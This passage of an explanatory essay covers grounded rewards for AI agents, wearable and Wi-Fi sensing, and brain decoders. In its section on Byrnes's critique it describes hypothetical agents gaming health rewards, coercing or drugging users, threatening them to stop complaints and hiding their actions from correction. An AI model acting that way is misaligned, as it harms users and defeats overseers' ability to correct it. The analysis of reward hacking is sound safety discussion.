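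An employee who opts out keeps some privacy but faces the same risk of replacement, because one person's recordings make little difference to an agent that learns from tens of thousands of people. That may be partly why the protesters demanded an end to the project instead of a right to opt out.

An individual right to refuse would still protect people's passwords and private messages, and Meta has now promised one if the project returns. But people may feel unable to refuse their employer. TechTarget notes that European law rarely treats employees' consent as freely given, and an employee who has just seen 8,000 colleagues lose their jobs may agree to the recording to avoid standing out. Meta could promise to keep managers from learning who had declined, but employees would have reason to doubt that promise, because before the exposure Bosworth had assured them that their recordings were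 "tightly controlled".

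## Wearable devices and sensors in rooms

Watches and wristbands can supply some of the information that screen recordings lack, such as how people slept or how their heart reacted to a meeting. Sensors in a bed or a Wi-Fi router can detect people who wear no device. Companies already use such measurements to predict people's health, and two AI researchers want to use them to define an AI's goals.

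### Turning measurements into an AI's goal

David Silver helped create the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward. In April 2025 they argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI has nearly exhausted the human data that can still improve it. They want future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and produced a hundred million more by itself.

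AlphaProof could learn from its own attempts because software checked whether each proof was correct. No software can check whether advice about sleep was good. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, but a rater can judge only whether a sleep plan looks sensible. Silver and Sutton argue that an AI trained on ratings cannot discover plans whose value its raters don't recognize. They propose grounded rewards, which are training signals taken from measured events in the world. For example, a wristband can measure whether the user slept longer.

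Their health assistant would earn reward from a combination of the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. It would also learn to predict how the user's body would respond to its advice, such as how their sleep might change if it recommended a gym instead of a podcast. The user's own reports, such as how tired they felt after exercising, could count too because they also measure the effects of the advice.

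Grounded rewards would give an AI a new reason to watch people. An AI that collects data only to improve its predictions can stop once more data would not help, but an agent with grounded rewards uses the measurements to judge whether it is succeeding, so it needs them for as long as it keeps learning. If the user takes off a wristband that supplies some of these measurements, the agent loses part of its reward.

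Developers would also have a reason to measure many people at once, because nobody can try a hundred million sleep plans on one person. Silver and Sutton point out that learning from the physical world is slow, since even a drug designed by AI has to go through real trials.

### Better readings without better health

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objected that a powerful AI could improve the readings without helping the user. It could force the user to exercise on pain of death, drug them to make them sleep longer, or attach their step counter to a paint shaker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's daily reward is

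reward = steps ÷ 10,000 + hours slept ÷ 8 − resting heart rate ÷ 100

| What happens | Steps counted | Hours slept | Resting heart rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | 6,000 | 6 | 70 | 0.65 |
| The user follows good advice | 8,000 | 7 | 68 | 0.995 |
| The agent uses a paint shaker | 60,000 | 6 | 70 | 6.05 |
| The same, with credit for at most 10,000 steps | 10,000 | 6 | 70 | 1.05 |

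Limiting the credit for steps removes most of the gain from cheating, but cheating still earns slightly more reward than giving good advice. Developers could find a way to detect paint shakers, but the agent would then have a reason to look for another loophole. They can't just tell it to make the user healthier because, as Byrnes writes in *Foom & Doom 2*, reward functions are written in code, not natural language. The code has to calculate health from something a device or a person reports.

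Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network, rather than a fixed formula like this one, choose and weight the measurements to suit the user's goal, then adjust the weights if the user is dissatisfied. A user worn out by all the walking could complain, and steps would then count for less. Byrnes replies that this helps only if some combination of measurements is safe for a powerful AI to maximize. If the AI can cheat on every combination, choosing among them is like choosing where to stand in a "snake pit". The AI could also prevent complaints by threatening the user until they report being satisfied.

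The disagreement is largely about whether people could correct a bad reward in time. Silver and Sutton expect to correct it by trial and error, as people do when they set goals for each other and notice someone gaming them. They admit that this offers no guarantee, and that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in. Byrnes accepts that trial and error works today, when developers see a program cheating, switch it off and change the reward. He expects this to fail once an AI is good enough at planning to anticipate the correction and hide what it is doing.

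Byrnes considers giving the agent only short-term goals, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour. An agent like that would have less reason to seize control, but it would lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

A reader argued in a comment on Byrnes's post that an AI that games its rewards would also write broken code and incorrect papers, so companies will have to solve the problem before they can build anything very powerful. Byrnes answered that a company could reward its AI only after checking that a project had made money. That would produce a profitable AI without making it care about anyone, and would work until the AI could take control of the reward itself.

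Sutton also replied to Byrnes on X. He thinks people worry too much about AI in general. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he told a conference that organizations and people who benefit from fear of AI are stoking it. Even if he is right about their motives, a reward based on heart rate could still be unsafe.

Byrnes's worst cases require an AI that can overpower its user. A health app that can only send messages can't force anyone onto a treadmill, and the user can ignore it. But it can still do some harm if it is rewarded for steps, because it then has an incentive to keep encouraging a user who has a sore knee and ought to rest.

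Both researchers have since started companies to pursue learning from experience. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. The company aims to build a superintelligence that never stops learning, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Investors had valued it at $5 billion by September 2026, according to Kahn's (2026) *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with a former student, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

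### How a model learns from a wristband

To predict someone's health from a wristband, an AI has to learn what the readings mean, and labeled examples are scarce. A wristband can record a pulse all day, but finding out whether the wearer has high cholesterol takes a blood test. Researchers therefore train a model on unlabeled recordings first, then use the labeled examples to teach it to predict particular facts about the wearer.

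Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, describe how Google did this with SensorFM, a model trained on data from five million users of Fitbit and Pixel watches. The training has four steps:

1. Arrange a day of data in a grid, with 1,440 minutes along one side and 34 measurements along the other, such as heart rate, steps and skin temperature.
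2. Hide parts of the grid.
3. Have the model compress what remains into a short summary, and use the summary to guess the hidden values.
4. Calculate the average of (guess − true value)² over the hidden values, and adjust the model to reduce it.

Real recordings already have gaps, for example while the wristband is charging. These gaps do not count toward the error, because the true readings are unknown.

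To predict a missing hour of heart rate, the model has to learn how hearts respond to walking and slow down during sleep, and how this wearer differs from other people. Its summary therefore contains clues about fitness and age that no single reading shows. Researchers can keep the model fixed and fit a simple formula that turns the summary into, say, the probability that someone smokes. *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables and Blood Biomarkers* (2026) does this with a similar model, which compresses a day of 26 signals, or 37,440 readings, into 384 numbers.

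Apple trained its model differently. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) used hourly values of 27 measures, including steps, walking speed and heart rate. They trained the model on pairs of weeks to give similar summaries when both weeks came from the same person and different summaries when they didn't. Training the model to guess hidden values had worked poorly in early tests, and they suspected that this method gives too much weight to measures the watch records constantly and too little to rare but informative ones, such as estimated fitness.

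Apple's method in effect trains a model to recognize people by their habits. Erturk and colleagues use it to predict health, but a summary of someone's data that stays similar from week to week and differs from everyone else's could also help re-identify them. Removing the wearer's name from a year of watch data may therefore protect their privacy less than it seems to.

The table compares the sizes of four such models. The figures for LSM, an earlier Google model, and for AnyPPG come from *BCG-FM* (2026), a paper by the bed-sensor maker Eight Sleep.

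| Model | People | Hours of data | What the model received |
|---|---|---|---|
| SensorFM (Google) | 5 million | 2 billion | Values for each minute |
| WBM (Apple) | 161,855 | 2.5 billion | Values for each hour |
| LSM (Google) | 165,000 | Up to 40 million | Values for each minute |
| AnyPPG | 58,000 | 100,000 | The raw pulse signal |

The hours are not directly comparable, because a raw pulse signal contains many readings a second. Google also says it trained SensorFM on more than a trillion minutes of data, but two billion hours is only 120 billion minutes.

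### What the models can predict

Narayanswamy and colleagues tested SensorFM on 35 tasks, using data from 13,985 people in three other studies. Most tasks concerned health, including diabetes, high blood pressure, depression scores and sleep problems. Others were to predict a person's age or weight, or whether they smoked, had a job or used Medicaid.

SensorFM beat an ordinary statistical model built on hand-picked features of the same signals in 34 of the 35 tasks. In a harder test, it beat predictions from demographics alone in 24 of the 30 tasks where researchers compared the two. Demographics were already good predictors of some conditions, including insulin resistance and diagnosed heart disease, and only the largest versions of SensorFM might improve on them. Demographics also help predict scores for heart disease risk because doctors calculate those scores partly from age and sex.

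Larger versions of SensorFM did better. Researchers often test a model on yes-or-no questions by pairing one person who has a condition with one who doesn't, then measuring how often the model gives the higher score to the person who has it. Guessing would be right half the time. Averaged over the tasks, the largest version of SensorFM was right about nine percentage points more often than the smallest. Narayanswamy and colleagues found that enlarging the model and its data together gave the most reliable gains, and that these gains had not yet leveled off, which gives companies a reason to collect data from still more people.

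A model can do much better than guessing and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. About 8% of the people in the smoking task smoked. Suppose, for illustration, that a model correctly classifies 80% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers. Out of 1,000 people, it would flag about 65 of the 81 smokers and 184 of the 919 non-smokers, so only about a quarter of those it flagged would smoke. Narayanswamy and colleagues say that SensorFM's predictions are for screening, not diagnosis. A doctor can follow up a prediction by asking the patient whether they smoke, but an insurer that raised premiums for everyone the model flagged would mostly be charging non-smokers more.

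The models may also work less well for people who rarely appear in the data. In the group used to test SensorFM, 79% of people were white and 4% were Black. Most people in Google's training data were women, while Erturk and colleagues report that Apple's study has too few women, older people and members of ethnic minorities.

There is much less evidence about mood. SensorFM's mental health tasks use questionnaire scores and diagnoses, which reflect weeks or years of someone's life. One of the studies also asked people several times a day how happy, calm or anxious they felt and who they were with, but none of the 35 tasks involved predicting these answers. *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists three datasets with emotion labels, which cover 44, 49 and 77 people. The largest dataset it lists with disease labels covers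 234,000. A model trained on a few dozen people may learn how anxiety affects those people's pulses without learning how it affects anyone else's.

Neither Google's 35 tasks nor the examples from Apple's researchers include personality or choices. The digital twins built from interviews and surveys had particular trouble predicting choices in economic games, and the wearable studies do not show that pulse data would help. Narayanswamy and colleagues also warn that comparing people is different from forecasting how one person will change. A model may detect that one user sleeps worse than another but be unable to predict when either will have a bad week.

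### Comparing a sensor with a question

In 26 of the 35 SensorFM tasks, the correct answers came from participants, who reported, for instance, whether they smoked and filled in an eight-question form about depression. The other nine tasks used blood tests or calculated risk scores. When the correct answers come from a questionnaire, a sensor can at best reproduce what the questionnaire would show in a couple of minutes.

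Sensors have a clearer advantage for things people don't know about themselves. Nobody can feel their own triglyceride level, and many people with early diabetes don't know they have it. A wristband can also take measurements every night for years, long after most people would have stopped filling in forms. These measurements help people, especially those whose watch prompts them to see a doctor in time.

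Sensors can also reveal information that a person would have refused to give. Erturk and colleagues mention pregnancy as a condition their model might detect, partly because it changes how people walk. Someone keeping a pregnancy secret can leave a question about it blank, but they cannot easily prevent the change in how they walk.

Companies can add new predictions without collecting more data. Narayanswamy and colleagues had AI agents write and try more than 30,000 programs that turn SensorFM's summaries into predictions. The resulting programs beat the simple formulas in 28 of the 35 tasks. The five million people whose data trained SensorFM had agreed to let Google use that data, without their names, to develop health and wellness products. They could not have known everything a later model could infer from it.

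Chatbots can then use these inferences in conversation. Google had Gemini 3 Flash write health summaries for 31 people, and four clinicians rated them without knowing what information the model had received. The clinicians preferred summaries that used SensorFM's predictions to summaries based only on demographics and daily readings. Summaries based on people's actual diagnoses and test results were not rated significantly higher than those based on the predictions. That could mean the predictions are good enough for this purpose, or that a summary based on a wrong prediction can read as well as one based on a fact.

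To measure how much a wristband adds once people have answered good questions, researchers need a study with both kinds of data. *OpenMHC* (2026) draws on one of the existing studies, My Heart Counts, which ran for ten years and used an app to collect sensor data and ask people about their mindset. Researchers could use such data to predict a later choice from the answers alone, then add the sensor readings and measure the improvement.

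### Glasses and pendants

Wristbands mostly measure the person wearing them, while camera glasses and listening pendants also record people nearby. EssilorLuxottica, which makes smart glasses with Meta, said it sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. Amazon agreed in July 2025 to buy Bee, whose wristband listens to its wearer's conversations and turns them into summaries and reminders. In December 2025, Meta bought Limitless, which made a pendant that does much the same.

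Wearable devices and sensors in rooms could give an AI information that existing records lack, such as how someone behaves at dinner or what they say but never write down. The experiment in which a volunteer wore camera glasses for 126 days suggests that AI models have trouble using such recordings to predict what a person will do next. Current models are much better at recognizing what is in a recording. In 2024, two Harvard students connected Meta's glasses to a face search engine and other online tools, and could find the names and addresses of some strangers they looked at.

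Meta's glasses show a small light while recording to warn people nearby. The light helps only those who notice it and know what it means, and 404 Media reported in 2025 that a hobbyist was disabling it for customers for $60. A pendant that records only sound is even easier to miss. Someone who notices a device can walk away or ask the wearer to stop recording.

### Sensors that nobody wears

Some sensors can measure people without being worn. Eight Sleep's bed sensor detects the tiny movements that heartbeat and breathing make in a mattress, and software separates the two. *BCG-FM* describes a model trained on these recordings. In a plot of the model's summaries of different nights, each user's nights formed a clear cluster. The model could probably learn to detect when someone else was in the bed, and a guest might not know that the bed was measuring them.

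Wi-Fi covers a whole home. A router's signal reaches a laptop directly and also by bouncing off walls, furniture and people. The signals that bounce travel farther, so their waves may arrive in step with the direct signal and strengthen it, or out of step and weaken it. Suppose the direct signal has strength 1 and a reflection from someone's body has strength 0.3. If the reflection travels an extra distance *d*, and the wavelength is λ, the combined strength is

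√(1 + 0.3² + 2 × 0.3 × cos(2π*d* ÷ λ))

At 5 gigahertz, λ is about 6 centimeters. When *d* is a whole number of wavelengths, the combined strength is 1.3. If the person moves 1.5 centimeters, *d* can change by 3 centimeters, which lowers the strength to 0.7. Even breathing is detectable, because a chest that moves half a centimeter can change *d* by one centimeter, which lowers the strength from 1.3 to about 1.18.

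Wi-Fi devices already measure such changes because they have to correct for them to communicate. They measure many frequencies at once, and a moving body affects each one differently because their wavelengths differ slightly. This produces a detailed pattern that depends on the person's size, build and way of walking. To recognize people, researchers record many walks by each person and train a neural network to give similar summaries to walks by the same person and different ones to walks by different people. Apple's researchers did much the same with weeks of watch data.

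### Recognizing people by Wi-Fi

Avola and colleagues at Sapienza University of Rome tested such a network in *WhoFi* (2025), using existing recordings of 14 people walking through a test area in a T-shirt, with a coat or with a backpack. The network's best match was the right person 95.5% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. The recordings contained full measurements of the Wi-Fi signal, which ordinary devices usually do not share, so an eavesdropper would need special software or equipment.

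*BFId* (2025), by Todt, Morsbach and Strufe of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes an easier way to identify people from Wi-Fi signals. Many modern routers aim their signal at the device they are serving. To help the router aim, the device regularly sends back a compressed description of how the signal arrived. This beamforming feedback is unencrypted, so anyone within range can read it. The researchers recorded the feedback while 197 people walked past, and a trained model identified them with almost 100% accuracy. The people did not need to carry a phone, because the signals passed between other devices in the room.

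Both systems only had to choose between people they already had data on. A system in real use would also detect strangers and misidentify some of them as people it had data on. If it had data on few of the people walking past, many of its matches could be wrong, as with programs that match anonymous accounts.

Homes and cafés are also more complicated than a laboratory. Several people may move at once, and rearranging the chairs changes how the signal bounces, even when nobody is there. A system also needs labeled examples before it can identify someone by name from their walk. A café could get these by matching the signals to card payments or to phones that join its Wi-Fi. Without names, the system could still detect that the same person came back every Tuesday.

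Detecting movement is much easier than identifying the person moving, and companies already sell products that do it. In 2025 Comcast, a US internet provider, introduced a feature, off by default, that detects movement using a customer's home Wi-Fi. The same year IEEE, the organization behind the Wi-Fi standards, published 802.11bf, a standard for how devices request and share sensing measurements. It should help products from different manufacturers work together. The Karlsruhe researchers had called for the standard to include privacy protections.

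Wi-Fi sensing could show an AI when people get up, how much they move and who spends time in which room. The identification studies did not test whether this information helps predict what people will do. For now, Wi-Fi's main advantage over a wristband is that it can monitor people who have not agreed to wear one.

### Taking off the wristband and leaving the room

Participants in Apple's study chose which kinds of data to share, and anyone can take off a watch. Taking it off for an hour can hide what the wearer did in that time. Google's model, SensorFM, fills the gap with what probably happened, so it would not reveal that the wearer spent the hour at a clinic. When Narayanswamy and colleagues removed an hour of readings from a day, SensorFM still estimated the day's total steps with 99.7% accuracy. This is weak evidence that it can recover the missing hour, because an hour is only about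 4% of a day and the total would usually have been roughly right anyway.

People who do not want a router to sense them have fewer options. Leaving their phone at home does not help, because the router senses how their body disturbs the signal. They can leave the room if they know about the sensing, but nothing about a router shows whether it is doing this. Wi-Fi also passes through walls, so people in an apartment may be within range of a neighbor's router even if they switch off their own.

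Manufacturers could encrypt the feedback that devices send to routers. That would stop a stranger in the street from reading it, but not the router's owner, who may be a landlord or an employer. Owners could post a notice, as many shops do for cameras. Customers who object could then go elsewhere, but a tenant or a hospital patient might not be able to.

If an agent's grounded reward came from a bedroom sensor, the reward would also depend on the sleep of a partner or child who never set the agent a goal. The agent might learn to keep the whole household quiet after ten because that improves the readings. Silver and Sutton let the user correct the agent by saying that they are dissatisfied, but the rest of the household would have no way to complain.

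## Recordings of brain activity

Wristbands and room sensors record what a body does, while brain-computer interfaces record brain activity and send it to a computer. The computer can use it to move a cursor, spell out words or estimate how tired someone is. Much of this work aims to help patients who cannot move or speak. Some alignment researchers, who try to make AI pursue what people want, hope brain recordings could also teach AI what people value.

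### The case for learning values from the brain

Sixteen researchers and specialists discussed this idea at a two-hour workshop in January 2023. According to a summary, *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, text and images are only artifacts of human thought and represent a tiny fraction of people's intentions and values. An AI that learned from the thoughts themselves might pick up some of the rest.

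Brain data could give an AI more and better data to learn from. Someone who answers questions for half an hour produces a page or two of text, while a scanner takes millions of measurements in that time, although much of what it records is noise. The measurements might also reveal how the person reached an answer. Suppose two people each return a lost wallet, one out of sympathy for the owner and the other out of fear of getting caught. They act the same way, but an AI that learned the second person's reason might keep the wallet when nobody was looking.

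Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, describe such training as a form of process supervision, in which developers train an AI to reproduce the steps towards a good answer as well as the answer. They expect brain data to be most useful where people find it hard to label examples, as with moral judgments, or to explain what they did, as when a driver avoids an accident. They also include intent, malice and duplicity, which may not match how a person behaves. People often hide these, so a recording that revealed them would be invasive even if it were used only to train an AI.

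In *WBE and DRL*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes a "middle way" between training AI from scratch, as developers usually do, and copying a particular brain in full, as supporters of whole brain emulation want to do. Gwern suggests using brain recordings as extra hints when training an ordinary AI. For example, an image model could learn to treat two pictures as similar if they cause similar activity in people's brains. The model would imitate brains in general, so nobody would have to map every neuron in one. Gwern also suggests using brain responses as a reward for things that are hard to label, such as feelings of safety or fairness.

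Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology, favors passive brain-computer interfaces, which estimate a person's mental state without any effort from them. In the Foresight Institute's interview *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals*, Zander distinguishes this from reading thoughts. A headset might detect that someone is surprised, but not what they are saying to themselves. Zander thinks continuous feedback from the brain could train AI far better than people's ratings do. A rating covers a whole answer, while a headset might register a reaction to each sentence. Germany's cybersecurity agency has invested €30 million in research on these devices.

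The workshop's most ambitious proposal was to measure all of humanity's well-being with brain devices and use the results to set an AI's goals. The AI's reward would then be grounded in people's brain activity. This would require more intimate surveillance than any wristband allows, although the purpose would be to benefit the people under surveillance.

### Objections to giving AI brain data

Brain data would also be useful to an AI that doesn't share people's goals. The pseudonymous writer niplav warns in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* that such an AI could take control of a person through a device that both records and stimulates the brain. A device that only records would prevent this, but the AI could still use it to learn about human psychology more quickly. Kumar and Garrabrant's warning that an accurate model of people makes manipulation easier would then apply. The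 workshop's participants were unsure whether these technologies would do more for alignment or for AI's general capabilities.

A second objection is that researchers lack theory more than data, since a recording does not show which activity reflects a want and which reflects an error. niplav doubts that the brain stores people's ultimate goals separately from their habits and their means of reaching those goals. Zander's feedback has a similar problem. If someone dislikes hearing that their business plan has a flaw, an AI that learned from that reaction would learn to flatter, even though the person may be glad of the warning an hour later.

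More data could make some AI systems harder to correct. Suppose an AI is 80% sure that its user wants plan A, and a correct choice scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Asking the user can raise the expected score by at most 0.2. If brain data makes the AI 99.9% sure, asking can add at most 0.001, and the AI may stop asking. That is fine if the AI is right, but if it has mistaken a craving for a value, it no longer has a reason to listen to the user's objections. A good method of value learning should therefore include an argument that more data improves the outcome.

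niplav's main objection is that a faster connection does not by itself make an AI safe. Someone with a brain implant could probably give an AI no instruction that they couldn't type, only give it sooner. If the implant makes people twice as good at supervising AI, an AI that becomes twice as capable cancels the advantage. This is a better argument against using implants to supervise AI than against using recordings to train it, since a recording might contain things a person could not type.

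### Training language models on scans of moral judgment

Mineault and colleagues cite an experiment that tested whether brain scans could improve a language model's moral judgment. The scans came from an older study at MIT, which used fMRI to record people's brain activity while they read short stories about moral, immoral and neutral acts and rated each act from 1 to 4.

The experimenters reduced each scan to 1,024 numbers, each describing activity in one region of the brain. They trained four language models, all small by current standards, to predict these numbers from the text of the story. They also trained the models on a standard set of questions about common-sense morality, then compared them with models trained only on the questions.

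After 450 training runs, the scans had produced no consistent improvement. One model gained 2.5 percentage points on the main test, which was within the margin of error. Mineault and colleagues suggest that the experiment may have had too little brain data.

The experimenters also found that the models' internal activity had not become a better match for the scans. The models had apparently learned little from the scans, so the experiment could not show whether the information in the scans would have helped. Even if the experiment had succeeded, it would have taught a model to agree with most people about simple cases, which is different from learning what one person values.

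Brain data has improved AI in other areas. Mineault and colleagues describe a study that trained three kinds of speech model on brain scans of people listening to stories. The models then did better on tasks that depend on meaning, such as identifying the type of a sentence.

### How a brain decoder works

What an AI could learn from brain data depends on what software can extract from it. A brain decoder is a program that turns recorded brain activity into words, images or intended movements. The best-known language decoder that does not require surgery is the one that Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published in 2023. It works in four steps:

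1. Record: a volunteer listens to many hours of stories in an fMRI scanner.
2. Learn: a program turns the words of the stories into numbers that represent their meaning, and learns how activity in each part of this volunteer's brain changes with those numbers.
3. Propose: when the volunteer hears a new story, a language model suggests several ways the text might continue.
4. Compare: the program predicts the brain activity that each suggestion would cause, keeps the suggestions closest to the real recording, and returns to step 3.

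The search combines two kinds of evidence:

P(words given the recording) ∝ P(recording given the words) × P(words)

The first factor on the right measures how well the words explain the brain activity. The second, which comes from the language model, measures how likely the words are in ordinary text. Suppose the text so far is "She sat down on the", and the language model gives "chair" a probability of 0.3 and "sofa" 0.1. If the recording fits "sofa" twice as well as "chair", "chair" still scores higher, 0.3 to 0.2. "Sofa" scores higher only if the recording fits it more than three times as well.

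When a recording of brain activity is weak, the language model used to decode it generates most of the text. *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (Maghsoudi, Kankanala et al., 2026) compared words that people heard with words they only imagined. The language model helped more with the imagined words, where the evidence from the brain was weaker. Decoded thoughts can therefore read fluently even when little of the text comes from the person.

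Researchers can check for this by running the decoder without real brain data. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) describes two such tests, one using the language model alone and one replacing the recording with random noise. Only performance above the scores on these tests can come from the brain data. Another problem is that some tests reuse sentences from the training data. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers must keep a whole story out of the training data to make a decoder recover new content.

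### The first story decoder

The volunteers in Tang's study spent 16 hours in the scanner listening to podcasts. The decoder recovered the gist of new stories rather than the exact words. In an example from Discover, a narrator did not know whether to scream, cry or run away, and instead said, "Leave me alone!" The decoded text included the screaming, the crying and the demand to be left alone, but it omitted running away and attributed the words to "she".

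Tang's team also tested whether the decoder could work without a person's cooperation. A decoder trained on one person's brain failed on another's, so in 2023 each person had to lie in a scanner for many hours to train their own. When volunteers heard two stories at once, the program decoded whichever one they chose to follow. The team concluded that it could decode only what someone was actively thinking about, so a person could still resist it by withholding their attention.

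### What decoders could do by late 2026

Much of the recent progress in reading brain activity without surgery comes from Meta, the company that recorded its employees' keystrokes. Meta's researchers tried to use brain activity alone to work out what people typed. They used EEG sensors on the scalp and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's tiny magnetic fields with a helmet-like scanner.

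In *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 35 healthy volunteers who typed sentences they had just memorized. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people for ten hours each as they typed 22,000 sentences in all.

Surgeons can also place electrodes inside the brain. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) used such implants to decode sentences that three people with severely impaired speech imagined saying. An earlier paper, *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023), reported on one of the same people physically trying to speak.

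| Task | Recording | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, 35 volunteers | EEG | 65% of characters |
| Typing, 35 volunteers | MEG | 29% of characters (18% for the best participant, 47% for the worst) |
| Typing, nine volunteers | MEG | 39% of words (22% for the best) |
| Imagined sentences, 50-word vocabulary | Implant | 14% to 33% of words |
| Imagined sentences, 125,000-word vocabulary | Implant | 26% to 54% of words |
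| Attempted speech, 125,000-word vocabulary | Implant | 24% of words |

Character and word error rates are not comparable, since one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. Decoding of attempted speech has also improved since 2023. Sankaran and Chiong (2026) write in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* that newer implant systems are nearly perfect with the same large vocabulary.

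The typing decoders reconstruct what people type, not their opinions or plans. The volunteers typed sentences that the researchers had given them, and the signal comes mainly from the part of the brain that moves the fingers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. A camera pointed at the keyboard would capture the same text with fewer mistakes. The decoder would be useful to someone who can no longer type, but the researchers tested only healthy people, and the system did not yet work in real time.

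The newer typing system also shows how a language model can hide a decoder's mistakes. The language model reduced word errors from 55% to 39% but raised character errors from 28% to 31%. When the signal is poor, the model tends to produce a grammatical sentence that is completely wrong. For one participant, it wrote "had she not fallen down the stairs" when the real sentence began "cars are not allowed".

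Decoding words that people hear is harder without surgery. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) used data from 723 people and found that words were easier to decode when people read them than when they heard them, and easier to decode from MEG than from EEG. In a current test for heard words, used in *Technical Report MEG2text* (2026), the program is given the time each word begins and ranks only 50 candidates, which is a much easier task than transcribing a conversation.

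Some decoders describe scenes instead of reconstructing words. Tomoyasu Horikawa's *Mind captioning* (2025) used fMRI scans of people watching short videos. A program estimated the meaning of a video's description from the scan, then replaced words in a draft until its meaning was close to the estimate. The method worked even without data from the brain's main language areas.

The study had six participants, who watched 2,196 videos in the scanner and later recalled some of them. According to Particle.news' *Mind-Captioning Study Turns fMRI Signals Into Coherent Text Descriptions*, the generated text identified the right video about half the time when participants were watching. When they were recalling, the text identified the right video out of 100 nearly 40% of the time for the best participants, compared with 1% for guessing. A program can therefore recognize a memory from brain activity.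 But the participants were deliberately recalling videos the researchers had chosen, so the result doesn't show that a scanner could find a memory someone was trying to conceal.

### Decoding speech that people did not mean to share

Kunz and colleagues also tested whether implants could pick up inner speech that nobody had asked for. A woman with an implant memorized three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. The researchers expected her to repeat the directions silently to herself. During the task, a program could identify the directions she was remembering with better-than-chance accuracy.

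The researchers then checked that they weren't just detecting plans to move her hand. The signal disappeared when she had to remember a single arrow, which she could do without words, and when she memorized a drawing made of lines. It grew stronger when they told her to remember the arrows as words instead of pictures.

In another test, two participants counted colored shapes on a screen, and the numbers the program decoded tended to rise as they counted. The program did much worse with free thought. When the researchers asked people to think about something such as a favorite movie quote, the program produced more words than when people tried to clear their minds, but the output was mostly gibberish. Kunz and colleagues did not publish this output because they could not tell whether it reflected what people were thinking.

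Decoders of private thought are difficult to train because researchers need recordings labeled with the thoughts, and only the thinker can supply the labels. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) recommends silent reading as a substitute because researchers know what the text says. A decoder that works on silent reading may still fail on daydreams, which may not consist of sentences.

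The implants also picked up other people's speech. A program could tell with 92% accuracy which of seven words one participant was listening to. Seven words is a small vocabulary, but a device that someone agreed to wear for their own speech might one day record what other people say to them.

### Needing less data from each person

A decoder that works on new people without much training would remove one obstacle to surveillance. Tang and the neuroscientist Alexander Huth have partly achieved this. UT Austin's *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* reports that they can now adapt the decoder to a new person after about an hour in the scanner watching silent videos. Someone who took part in the long training has watched the same videos, so a converter can learn which activity in the new person's brain corresponds to which activity in the earlier participant's.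 It can then translate the new person's recordings into a form the existing decoder can use.

The results were similar to those from the full training. The shorter training could help people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, who might not be able to follow 16 hours of stories. But it also requires less of someone whose mind another person wants to read, because they only have to watch a film.

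Other decoders also benefit from data on more than one person. DeepLearning.AI's *text without typing* reports that training Meta's typing decoder on all nine volunteers together cut the median word error rate by more than a quarter, compared with training on each person alone. *NeuroFusion*, which reconstructs the images people are looking at, could adapt to new data with as little as a quarter of the usual amount.

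In some settings, data from the person being decoded still matters most. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) found that recording each person for longer helped more than recording more people, though it covered only eight people. Both the typing decoder and the UT Austin decoder were trained on data from every person they decoded. These programs therefore can't decode someone whose brain activity has never been recorded, but they may work on someone who has spent an hour in a scanner.

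More data will probably keep improving the typing decoder. As its training data grew from about 20 hours to 90, the character error rate before language-model correction fell from about 50% to 25%. The rate fell about 12 percentage points with each doubling of the data, with no sign of slowing. A company with thousands of hours of recordings could have a much better decoder than any in these studies.

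### Comparing ways to record a brain

The most detailed recordings require surgery, but the recordings that reveal the most are not always the most detailed.

| Method | Detail | Risk to the body | How someone can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Fast, but the skull blurs the signal | Very low | Take off the headset, if they know it is recording |
| MEG | Fast and sharper than EEG | Very low | Stay out of the scanner, or move their head |
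| fMRI | About a millimeter, but only about one image a second | Low for most people | Stay out of the scanner, move, or think about something else |
| Electrodes on the brain's surface | A few millimeters, and fast | Surgery to open the skull | Refuse the operation, or switch off the device |
| Electrodes in the brain | Individual cells or small groups, and fast | Surgery, and some damage to tissue | Refuse the operation, or switch off the device |

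Dolan's *Scientists decode typed sentences from brain activity without surgery* notes that brain surgery risks bleeding and infection. Electrodes are also hard to keep working for years. The workshop's participants also worried about the "butcher number", the ratio of cells an electrode damages to cells it records. They considered it far too high for recording a whole brain this way.

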